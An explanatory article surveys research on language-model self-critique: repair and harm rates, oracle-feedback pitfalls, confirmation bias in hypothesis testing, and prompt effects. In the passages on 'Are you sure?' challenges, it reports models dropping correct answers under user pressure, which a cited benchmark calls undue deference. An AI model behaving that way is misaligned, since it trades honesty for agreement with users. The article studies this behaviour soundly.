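# Self-critique in large language models: how they search for, weigh and act on evidence against their own answers

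## Self-critique, and the human habit it is compared with

In work on large language models, self-critique is a model's assessment of its own answer, usually followed by a revision. Psychologists had already asked whether people who review an answer look for and weigh the evidence against it as readily as the evidence in its favour, and self-critique raises the same question about models. It also raises the practical question of whether the revised answers are right more often than the originals.

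A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. In a chat, the text is a conversation, and each message from the user or the model is a turn. At every new turn, the model reads the conversation so far as one text, including its own earlier answers, with markers that show who wrote what. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought. Self-critique can therefore happen in a separate turn, when someone asks for it, or inside a chain of thought, where the model may re-check a step without being asked.

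### An answer, a critique and a revision

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes several complete examples from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period. In one, Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't show up. She has invited 16 friends and the bags cost $2 each, so she needs 12 bags, for a total of $24. The model's first answer subtracted the absent quarter, leaving 12 guests, but then also multiplied 12 by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and a total of $18.

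The next user message was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replied that it had made a mistake, then multiplied 16 by three quarters and arrived at 12 bags and 24 dollars. In a final message, the user asked it to improve the answer in light of the problems found, and it again answered 24 dollars.

The final answer was correct, but the critique misdiagnosed the original error. It identified the mistake as the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is what the problem states, and never mentioned that the first answer had subtracted the absentees twice. Scoring only final answers will miss this misdiagnosis.

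The same sequence of messages also turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost 5 dollars, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, 75 dollars. When asked to find problems, it multiplied the daily cost of 2.50 dollars by 15, the number of packs, instead of 30, the number of days. Its final answer was 37.50 dollars. In another example, about flocks of sheep, the model found nothing wrong and kept its correct total of 260. The request may have contributed to the yogurt error, since it implied that there were problems to find.

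*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of this loop. A single model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step and no further training. Each revision prompt contains the earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop ran for at most four rounds. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the methods that improve answers by using more computation when the model answers.

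Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, but gains varied widely by task. In dialogue, raters' preference for GPT-4's replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On mathematical word problems, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the critique, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics grew to more than 5 points.

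Critiquing an answer with outside information about whether it is right is quite different from critiquing it without any, so the two procedures need different names. Huang and colleagues introduced the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a model critiquing and revising its own answer without such information. *External feedback* is information from outside the model, such as the result of running code, search results, or comments from a person or another model. *Oracle feedback* is external feedback that comes from the answer key.

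Oracle feedback can be easy to overlook in a write-up. The experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined used the answer key to decide when to stop the loop. The loop ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so revision could fix wrong answers but could not spoil right ones. This differs from ordinary use, since someone who already has the answer key has little reason to ask a model. GPT-3.5's score on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction without it.

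### How people search for evidence

The human side of the comparison begins with a number puzzle in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by writing down their own triples, with a reason for each. After each triple, they heard whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students first thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. If a student with that idea tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, they hear "yes" both times and do not learn that the idea is too narrow.

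Six students announced the correct rule at the first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one announced nothing. To measure how they had searched, Wason compared the reasons each student had written down with the triples written alongside and after them. He divided the number of triples that contradicted the reasons by the number that fitted. This incompatible-to-compatible ratio, or I:C, averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. Fifteen of the 22 never wrote a triple that contradicted their reasons. The 22 also tried fewer triples before announcing a rule, averaging 3.68 against 8.0 for the six.

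In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's puzzle to eleven language models. By their count, 21 of Wason's 29 students eventually found the rule. Their ratio is simpler than Wason's because it compares each test only with the hypothesis the model holds at that moment.

The group had only six students, and they were self-selected, so a high ratio may be a sign of careful students rather than the cause of their success. Among students who tried again after a first wrong rule, the ratio was 0.50 for those who then found the right rule and 0.19 for those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance.

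After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule in more than half of cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first proposed that the middle number was the mean of the outer two. When told that this was wrong, she tried new triples "to test this theory" and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule. She gave up after 45 minutes. A language model that rewrites a solution and reaches the same wrong number would be doing something similar, at least on the surface.

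Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that people needn't stop testing cases that fit their hypothesis, because such tests can refute it. If the guess is still "increasing by two" but the hidden rule is "consecutive even numbers", the triple 1, 3, 5 fits the guess and breaks the rule, so it refutes the guess. A triple that breaks the guess can never do this, because any triple that doesn't go up by two also breaks the rule. Tests that fit the guess are useless in Wason's puzzle because he chose a rule broader than the guesses people tend to make. Outside the laboratory, people usually can't tell whether their guess is too narrow or too broad.

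Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis. Let $p(t)$ be the share of all cases that really have the property of interest, and $p(h)$ the share that the hypothesis picks out. Write $z^+$ for the chance that a case inside the hypothesis turns out to lack the property, and $z^-$ for the chance that a case outside it turns out to have the property. If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that $p(h) \approx p(t)$, then

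$$z^+ \approx \frac{1-p(t)}{p(t)}\, z^-$$

Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that 100 people fit a hypothesis about who has it, but only 60 of them are ill. The hypothesis wrongly includes 40 people and misses another 40 who are ill. Examining someone who fits it has a 40 in 100 chance of revealing an error, compared with 40 in 900 for someone who doesn't. When a hypothesis covers as many cases as actually have the property, and these are fewer than half of all cases, testing a case that fits is more likely to reveal an error. Wason's puzzle doesn't meet the first condition, because "increasing by two" covers far fewer triples than "increasing" does.

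Klayman and Ha call the preference for fitting tests a positive test strategy and treat it as a sensible default that sometimes fails. They cite a 1980 variant of the puzzle in which the experimenters answered each triple with a made-up label, DAX or MED, instead of yes or no. People in this version made even fewer tests they expected to fail, but solved the puzzle much more often, because they treated the two labels as two rules and looked for examples of each. A low I:C ratio therefore describes a way of searching, and is evidence of a fault only where the tests the searcher passed over would have been more informative.

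### How people weigh evidence, and whose arguments they doubt

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) studied evidence that people already had in their heads. Volunteers answered two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated how likely they were to be right. Under ordinary instructions, they were right 62.9% of the time, but their average confidence was 72.0%. On another set of questions, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each option. They were then right 66.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 69.7%, so their overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. The rise in correct answers was not statistically significant.

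A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, compared the effects of supporting and contradicting reasons. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues scored calibration by the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual success, where zero is perfect. Writing a supporting reason barely changed the score (0.020 to 0.018), presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. A contradicting reason improved it from 0.015 to 0.009. One of each did not reliably improve it, and the contradicting reasons in that group often only qualified the supporting one.

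People also found the task hard. Of the 66 volunteers who had to argue against their own answers, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, but the result held when they were included. Even when people wrote down counter-evidence (evidence against the answer they currently held), it had little bearing on their confidence. In the first experiment, confidence correlated 0.56 with the combined strength of the reasons for the chosen answer and 0.00 with the combined strength of the reasons against it. Arguing against their own answers improved people's sense of how far to trust those answers, but barely changed how often they were right (63.8% before, 65.3% after).

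*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people go easier on an argument because it is their own. Participants solved five short logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters swapped the labels, presenting the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's and a different answer as the participant's own.

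About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Among those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66% and 69%) than their arguments for right ones (41% and 43%).

Participants who rejected the "other person's" argument kept the answer labelled as their own, so plain reluctance to change could account for part of the 56%, though it can't easily account for the gap between right and wrong answers. Participants also believed that they and the other person had reached different conclusions, so the design mixes the effects of authorship and disagreement. Trouche and colleagues think that disagreement may be what sharpens people's judgement. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a report on the study in Discover magazine, adds that the people who spotted the trick,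 and so dropped out of the analysis, tended to have done well on the logic problems. Those who remained may have been paying less attention.

Another result from the second experiment is closer to self-correction. Trouche and colleagues first asked participants for a quick, intuitive answer, then asked them to argue for it and gave them the option to change it. On the problem that the researchers later tampered with, participants changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, which is not a reliable difference. The share of right answers on that problem fell from 63% to 57%, while the average score over all five problems stayed at 2.9.

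### Four asymmetries

The phrase "confirmation bias" covers several of these findings at once, and for language models it helps to keep four asymmetries apart.

The first asymmetry is in seeking evidence, where a model mostly proposes tests that its hypothesis should pass when other tests could have refuted it. Wason studied this in people, and Klayman and Ha's objection applies to it. The second is in weighing evidence the model already has, where evidence against its answer moves it less than equally good evidence in favour. Koriat and colleagues studied the human parallel. Third, a model may review the same text more gently if the conversation presents it as the model's own work rather than someone else's. Fourth, revision can repair wrong answers more or less often than it spoils right ones, which researchers express as a repair rate and a harm rate. This last asymmetry determines whether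 self-critique is worth doing, and it is the only one of the four that has no bearing on motives or favouritism.

A model may show any of these asymmetries without the others. It could test only examples that fit its hypothesis, yet drop the hypothesis as soon as one is answered "no". It could review its own work and a stranger's with equal severity, but do both badly. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for expecting such a mixture. It measured four families of bias in three language models and found that they responded differently to instructions meant to reduce them. The instructions made the models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options, a gain of 40.5 points, but lowered accuracy on a set of judgement problems by 4.4 points. This is only an analogy, because none of those families is one of the four asymmetries here.

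The yogurt problem is a more direct example. GPT-3.5 answered correctly, checked its answer for faults, and then changed it to a wrong one. This is close to the opposite of confirmation bias.

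## How self-critique is run and scored

### Two steps or three

Researchers usually run self-critique in two or three steps. In the two-step protocol, the model answers a question, then rereads the question along with its answer and writes a final version. In the three-step protocol, the model writes a critique of its first answer, then revises the answer with that critique in its context. GPT-3.5's gift-bag exchange used the three-step protocol.

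Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used both. Their two-step tasks included satisfiability problems, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. In the second prompt, they told the model to act as a strict, sceptical verifier, check each condition in turn, and then confirm or correct its solution, so the model checks and revises in a single reply.

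The experiment on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had the model answer a question, critique its answer and then revise it. For the critique, the model was told to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and to flag an error only if it could identify a specific mistake of fact or logic. If it found none, it was to write "No errors found." It was not to give a new answer at this stage. The last prompt contained the question, the first answer and the critique, with instructions to fix any errors identified in the critique and otherwise keep the original logic.

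When an attempt fails, a written critique helps researchers tell whether the model missed the error or found it but failed to fix it. The critique also requires another call to the model. One round takes three calls, and two rounds take five by Huang and colleagues' count.

Prompts also differ in how they label the answer. For BBEH, Stav and colleagues called it the "proposed answer" in the critique prompt and did not say who wrote it. In their versions of Wordle and Hangman, they told the model that another player had suggested the guess, although the same model had made it. Both procedures count as intrinsic self-correction, but neither tests how a model treats work identified as its own.

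### Four outcomes and a break-even point

To score a round of self-critique, researchers compare the model's answers before and after the critique with the answer key. Each question has one of four outcomes: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong. Wrong to wrong includes cases where the model keeps its wrong answer and cases where it switches to a different wrong answer.

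Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $w$ the repair rate and $h$ the harm rate. Revision preserves a share $1-h$ of the right answers. It also repairs a share $w$ of the wrong ones, which make up $1-a$ of the total. Accuracy after revision is therefore

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)w$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change in accuracy, $(1-a)w - ah$, which is the share of answers repaired minus the share spoiled. Revision breaks even when these are equal:

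$$\frac{w}{h} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When 90% of first answers are right, the right-hand side is 9, so a critic must be nine times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to break even. Out of 1,000 questions, the model starts with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If revision spoils 2% of the right answers, the model loses 18, so it has to repair 18% of the wrong ones to make up the loss.

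In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) uses the same accounting and points out how steeply the required ratio rises with accuracy. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1 in 19 (about 5.3%) lowers overall accuracy even if revision repairs every wrong answer.

The same critic can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one, so a drop in the strong model's accuracy wouldn't mean that its critiques were worse. Suppose revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 8% of right ones. A model that starts at 75% accuracy rises to 79%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 89.4%.

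Many studies report only accuracy before and after revision, which doesn't show how often the model spoils right answers or repairs wrong ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revision. From those totals, Reitich could establish only that revision spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and repaired anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones.

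The rates $w$ and $h$ aren't fixed traits of a model, so even when researchers report them, they apply to a particular procedure and set of questions. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading worked solutions by Mistral, another open model. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles swapped, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Each model was reading another model's solutions rather than critiquing its own, but the same caution applies to self-critique.

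### A worked example, and what happens after many rounds

Stav and colleagues gave 400 BBEH multiple-choice questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It got 35.0% right at first. Revision repaired 12.75% of all the answers and spoiled 13.25%, leaving it at 34.5%. In whole questions, the results were:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
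| Right at first | 87 | 53 | 140 |
| Wrong at first | 51 | 209 | 260 |
| Total | 138 | 262 | 400 |

The model repaired 51 of 260 wrong answers, so $w$ is about 20%, and spoiled 53 of 140 right ones, so $h$ is about 38%. A right answer was therefore almost twice as likely to be lost as a wrong one was to be fixed. The percentages of all answers don't show this difference because they divide both counts by the same total. Although 104 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, the number of right answers fell by only two, and only because the model started with many more wrong answers than right ones.

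If the model kept revising with the same two rates, accuracy would settle where repairs and losses cancel out. Setting $(1-a)w = ah$ and solving for $a$ gives the long-run accuracy:

$$a^{*} = \frac{w}{w+h}$$

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the long-run accuracy $a^{*}$ is about 34%. This is also the break-even accuracy, so revising lowers a model's accuracy if it starts above $a^{*}$ and raises it if it starts below. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to $a^{*}$ by $1-w-h$, which is about 0.43 here. Claude Haiku 4.5 started less than one percentage point above $a^{*}$, so revising could lower its accuracy only slightly.

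Stav and colleagues ran only one round, so the 34% is an extrapolation that assumes constant rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested the assumption. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models. When they artificially raised or lowered the starting accuracy, accuracy converged to the same value.

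However, their set-up made constant rates more likely, because they gave the model only its latest answer in each round, with no record of earlier ones. The questions that are easiest to repair also tend to get repaired first, which should lower the repair rate among the rest. The long-run figure is most useful for predicting whether repeated revision will raise or lower accuracy, and less reliable as a forecast of accuracy in the tenth round.

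### Confidence and critique

In the earlier paper *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split self-correction into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones. They measured the first with a Confidence Level, which equals $1-h$, and the second with a Critique Score, which equals $w$. "Confidence" here means only that the model keeps right answers when it revises, regardless of how sure it sounds. They estimated both numbers by sampling several answers to each question.

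The standard second prompt just repeated the question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the eleven models' Confidence Levels ranged from 87.9% to 99.9%, and their Critique Scores from 3.7% to 48.1%. Most of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, kept their right answers but also most of their wrong ones.

Two models with similar initial accuracy show why the repair rate and the harm rate both matter. Llama-3-70B started at 90.7%, so its repair rate had to be 9.8 times its harm rate to break even. The actual ratio was about 18, and accuracy rose to 92.7%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% and needed a ratio of 14.6. Its actual ratio was about 7.5, so accuracy fell to 92.1%, even though it kept 96.8% of its right answers.

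Yang and colleagues also proposed a single score for comparing models that start from different accuracies:

$$\text{RSS} = \frac{a' - a^2}{2a - 2a^2}$$

The Relative Self-correction Score measures how much revising helps, not how accurate the final answers are. A score of 0.5 means accuracy did not change. If $a$ is the accuracy before revision, a model scores 0 when it corrects no wrong answers and keeps each right one with probability $a$. It scores 1 when it keeps every right answer and corrects each wrong one with probability $a$. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, which gives a score of 0.67. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.37, although its final accuracy was 14 points higher than Llama-3-8B's.

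Changing the second prompt revealed the main trade-off, between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. When that prompt merely repeated the question, Llama-3-8B kept 90.9% of its right answers and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over three sets of questions. These figures changed to 96.2% and 14.6% with a prompt encouraging confidence, and to 67.8% and 48.7% with one encouraging criticism. Worked examples in the prompt had similar effects, depending on whether they showed a model keeping a right answer or correcting a wrong one.

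Results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, suggest why. With only two possible answers, every change either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. When asked the same question again, Llama-3-8B changed 29.8% of its wrong answers and 14.0% of its right ones. With the critical prompt, it changed 62.3% and 45.4%. The gap between the two rates grew only from 15.8 to 16.9 points, so the prompt made the model more likely to change any answer but barely better at choosing which ones to change. Putting the critical prompt's rates into the accuracy formula gives a fall from 62.3% to about 57.5%, whereas repeating the question raised accuracy to 64.8%.

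Further training could improve a model's ability both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones, but only with a balanced set of examples. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on BoolQ examples in which the first answer was always wrong. The model then changed nearly all its answers, correcting 98.9% of the wrong ones and keeping only 1.3% of the right ones. After training on examples in which the first answer was always right, it changed almost none. Trained on a mixture of the two, it kept 83.7% of its right answers and corrected 57.8% of its wrong ones, and revision raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%.

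### What makes a test unfair

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and concluded that many positive results came from tests that favoured revision. They argued that researchers had conflated several questions, including whether a model can improve on its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside help, and whether the whole procedure beats other methods. An experiment may answer only one of these.

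The most obvious fault is oracle stopping, which means using the answer key to end the loop. This forces the harm rate $h$ to zero, so the long-run accuracy $w/(w+h)$ becomes 100% for any repair rate $w$ above zero. A program that guessed at random among the remaining options on a multiple-choice test would also eventually reach 100%. When Yang and colleagues gave models such an oracle, accuracy did rise to 100%.

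A weak first prompt also inflates the gain from revision. If the model gets its full instructions only when it revises, part of the improvement comes from those instructions. Kamoi and colleagues found that some of the first prompts in *Self-Refine* contained worked examples with wrong labels. Huang and colleagues re-ran a *Self-Refine* task in which the model had to write text containing a list of required words. With the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 after revision. When they put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

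The BBEH test of Claude Haiku 4.5 has a milder form of this problem. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new information about the task. But the first multiple-choice prompt told the model to answer with one letter, and the last added "You may think step by step", so some of the 51 repairs may come from extra room to reason. This difference should have favoured revision, which makes the small drop in accuracy harder to attribute to the prompts.

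Kamoi and colleagues apply the same standard to outside help. If a model can search the web when it revises, it should also be able to search before its first answer. But they consider it fair to let a model run code only when it revises, because there is nothing to run until it has written some.

Studies also often omit a resampling baseline, which uses the same number of calls to make fresh attempts at the question and chooses the answer by majority vote. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell whether critique helped, because a model that samples its words at random may give a different answer when asked again. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison for a related method, in which copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers to grade-school maths problems. A single attempt got 76.7% right, a debate using nine responses got 83.0%, and a majority vote over nine independent responses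 got 88.2%.

Tests can also understate how well self-critique works. Kamoi and colleagues ask researchers who report failures to use strong critique prompts and to state clearly which claim they have refuted. They also recommend scoring the critiques directly, because final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model failed to find its errors or failed to fix them.

### Prompts that hint at an error

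A critique prompt can also bias the result by suggesting that the answer is wrong, as the prompt before GPT-3.5's yogurt mistake did. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral prompts on other models, and accuracy still depended on the wording. Llama-2's accuracy on grade-school maths was 62.0% before critique. It fell to 43.5% after a prompt that began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect", and to 58.0% after "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation."

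"Are you sure?" is a subtler hint. It contains no evidence, but people often ask it when they suspect a mistake. *Certainty robustness* (2026) bases a benchmark on this challenge and treats a change from a right answer to a wrong one as instability or undue deference to the user.

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) asked six models whether causal claims about short scenarios were valid. They then challenged 20 right answers from each model with the prompt "Are you sure this is correct? Please re-evaluate the causal link critically." OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abandoned four of its 20 right answers, the older GPT-4 Turbo abandoned one, and the other four models abandoned none.

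Four out of 20 is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. In a larger run in April 2026, with about 49 right answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned none when asked whether it was sure and 30% when told it was incorrect. But its error rate on the benchmark had risen from 3.7% to about 99%, with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suggest that OpenAI may have changed the model behind the same name, and they warn against comparing the runs. A fault in the scoring could also explain such a large jump. Neither run is a sound basis for a general claim about GPT-5.2.

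GPT-4 Turbo's April results are easier to use because its error rate was stable. When asked whether it was sure, it corrected 53.5% of its wrong answers and changed 6.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. When Chang and Geng told it that it had been incorrect, without explaining why, these rates rose to 81.8% and 30.6%. On a yes/no question, that message reveals the correct answer, unless the model was already right, in which case it is misleading. A researcher who sends it only after wrong answers is supplying oracle feedback and will see the corrections but not how often the same message makes the model abandon a right answer.

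GPT-4 Turbo's initial accuracy was 87.5%, so it needed a repair rate seven times its harm rate to break even. Telling the model that it was incorrect gave a ratio of only 2.7, and doing so after every answer would have cut accuracy to about 71%. Asking "Are you sure?" gave a ratio of 8.8, just enough for a small gain. That gain is based on three spoiled answers out of 49. In another run, the model spoiled four and repaired 52.9% of its wrong answers, which gives a ratio of about 6.5 and a small loss instead of a gain.

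## Which evidence a model looks for when it tests its own hypothesis

In most self-critique experiments, the question already contains all the information the model needs. But a model that runs experiments, searches documents or debugs code also has to choose which evidence to collect. If it collects only evidence that fits its hypothesis, it may never see the evidence that would refute that hypothesis, however fairly it weighs what it finds. Researchers have studied this choice in number puzzles, where the model proposes its own tests, and in document searches, where it writes its own queries.

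### Wason's puzzle with many rules

Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a version of Wason's puzzle with many possible rules instead of one. A game starts with three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model states its best guess at the rule, proposes a new triple and learns whether the triple fits. It repeats this cycle until it has made 45 tests. Unlike Wason's students, the model gets no feedback on its guesses and can't choose when to make them. Because the model must guess before each test, the researchers always know which hypothesis it has just stated.

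In one example game, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the first triple is (12, −36, −36). The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tries (2, 4, 4) and then (4, 6, 6), gets a "yes" both times, and repeats its guess after each. In a second example, which uses a different prompt, the model makes the same first guess but tries (2, 4, 6). This triple fits the rule but not the guess, so the model switches to the correct rule.

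The 80 test games use 16 rules in four sets of four. Every starting triple fits all four rules in its set. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits these four: all the numbers are odd, the middle number is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of 3. The model plays each starting triple four times, with a different hidden rule each time. A model that always makes the same first guess for a given triple can therefore be right on that guess in at most a quarter of the games.

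To classify a test, a second language model turns the latest guess into a short computer program, which checks whether the proposed triple satisfies the guess. If it does, the test is compatible with the hypothesis, and otherwise it is incompatible. Let $I_e$ and $C_e$ be the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in game $e$, up to the first correct guess. Then

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

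A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. The ratio pools the tests from all the games, so an unsolved game with 45 tests affects it much more than one solved after five. One of the researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197. It is less certain that the stated guess is the model's settled hypothesis. When the researchers replayed 100 of one model's guesses ten times each, from the same point in the game, the new guess matched the original 81.6% of the time.

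The results below are for the ordinary instructions. The eleven rows cover eight models, because Alibaba's three Qwen3 models each have two rows, one with thinking mode off and one with it on. In thinking mode, a model writes a chain of thought before each reply.

| Model | Thinking mode | Games solved (of 80) | Solved on the first guess | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 5 (6%) | 1 | 0.35 |
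| Qwen3-8B | on | 17 (21%) | 7 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 18 (23%) | 14 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 27 (34%) | 10 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 26 (33%) | 18 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 33 (41%) | 12 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 17 (21%) | 4 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | on | 28 (35%) | 6 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | off | 9 (11%) | 9 | 0.25 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 40 (50%) | 9 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 58 (73%) | 7 | 0.66 |

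Every ratio is below 1, so every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its current guess. Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games. This pattern was weaker among models without thinking mode than among those with it.

The Qwen3 results weaken the case that a higher I:C ratio causes success. All three model sizes solved more games with thinking mode on, but their I:C ratios fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 for Qwen3-32B. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't come from reduced confirmation bias. Thinking mode presumably helps the models draw better conclusions from their tests.

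The first-guess column supports this explanation. GPT-4o solved nine games, all before its first test, and solved none of the other 71 despite running 45 tests in each. Qwen3-14B without thinking mode had the highest ratio in the table but solved only four games by testing. An incompatible test is useful only if the model learns from the result. Some of these tests may also have been accidental, since a model that misapplies its own rule will sometimes propose a triple that breaks it.

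Jhaveri and colleagues also ran a version in which they listed the candidate rules for the model, told it that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The ratio still correlated moderately with success (0.34). A prompt that encouraged contradicting tests raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model still solved 79% of games, the same as without the prompt. The researchers suggest that this version was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

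### Prompts that encourage contradicting tests

Jhaveri and colleagues took two such prompts from research on people. *Dual-Goal* borrows its labels from the human version of the puzzle: triples that fit the hidden rule are DAX, all others are MED, and the model must state a rule for each group. These labels give the model the same information as "yes" or "no". *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick one feature of the previous triple, build a triple with the opposite feature, and see whether the new triple still fits the rule. If it does, the feature is probably irrelevant.

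The reported average rise in success, from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the six models with thinking mode across the two prompts. Dual-Goal raised these models' success by 14.8 percentage points and Think-in-Opposites by 12.3, and both prompts also raised their I:C ratios. Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised success by 6.3 points and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6.0, with no reliable change in the ratio. Across all eleven rows of the table, average success rose from about 32% to 39%.

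Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-32B without thinking mode fell from 26 solved games to 8. Its correct first guesses fell from 18 to 8, so more than half of the loss came before it ran any test. Stating two rules at once may simply have been harder. Whether Dual-Goal helped also depended on the type of rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 6 to 14 solved games out of 15 on rules about positive and negative numbers, but from 13 to 8 out of 15 on rules about odd and even numbers.

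The Think-in-Opposites prompt ends with an instruction to test both triples that confirm the model's idea and triples that contradict it. A higher I:C ratio under this prompt therefore partly measures whether the model follows instructions. The rise in solved games is better evidence that the advice helped, since the prompt contained no hint about the rules.

The researchers then used distillation to train models to test this way without the prompt. They collected 72,000 tests that a teacher model had made under Think-in-Opposites, along with its reasoning, and trained a student model to produce the same replies with only the ordinary instructions. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own replies, went from 41% to 64% of games solved, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. Qwen3-8B went from 21% to 35% when trained on its own replies, a gain just short of statistical significance, and to 59% when trained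 on Qwen3-32B's.

Qwen3-8B also reached 44% after training on tests that the larger model had made under the ordinary instructions, but its ratio did not reliably change. Some of the 59% may therefore have come from copying a stronger model, whether or not that model was trying to refute its own guesses.

### Whether the training carries over

In the Blicket test, which Jhaveri and colleagues adapted from an experiment with children, a machine turns on when certain objects are on it. The player has to work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs any, all or exactly one of them. The habit clearly transferred to this game only in Qwen3-32B. In 192 games, that model went from 57% to 77% after its training on the number puzzle, and its I:C ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance, and the versions trained on the larger model's tests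 made no significant gains either.

On the mathematics test, by contrast, the smaller model gained more. The models attempted problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American school contest, and from a harder set called Beyond AIME. After each wrong answer, they got a message that began "Your answer was incorrect. Please try again." They had up to five retries, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

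Qwen3-8B's final score rose from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on Beyond AIME after training on the number puzzle. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The retry message was oracle feedback and the procedure stopped at the first right answer, so the experiment did not test intrinsic self-correction. In this setup, anything that makes a model try something different after a failure will tend to raise the score. The gain may show that training made Qwen3-8B less likely to repeat a failed solution. A resampling baseline would have helped to test this, but the experiment did not include one.

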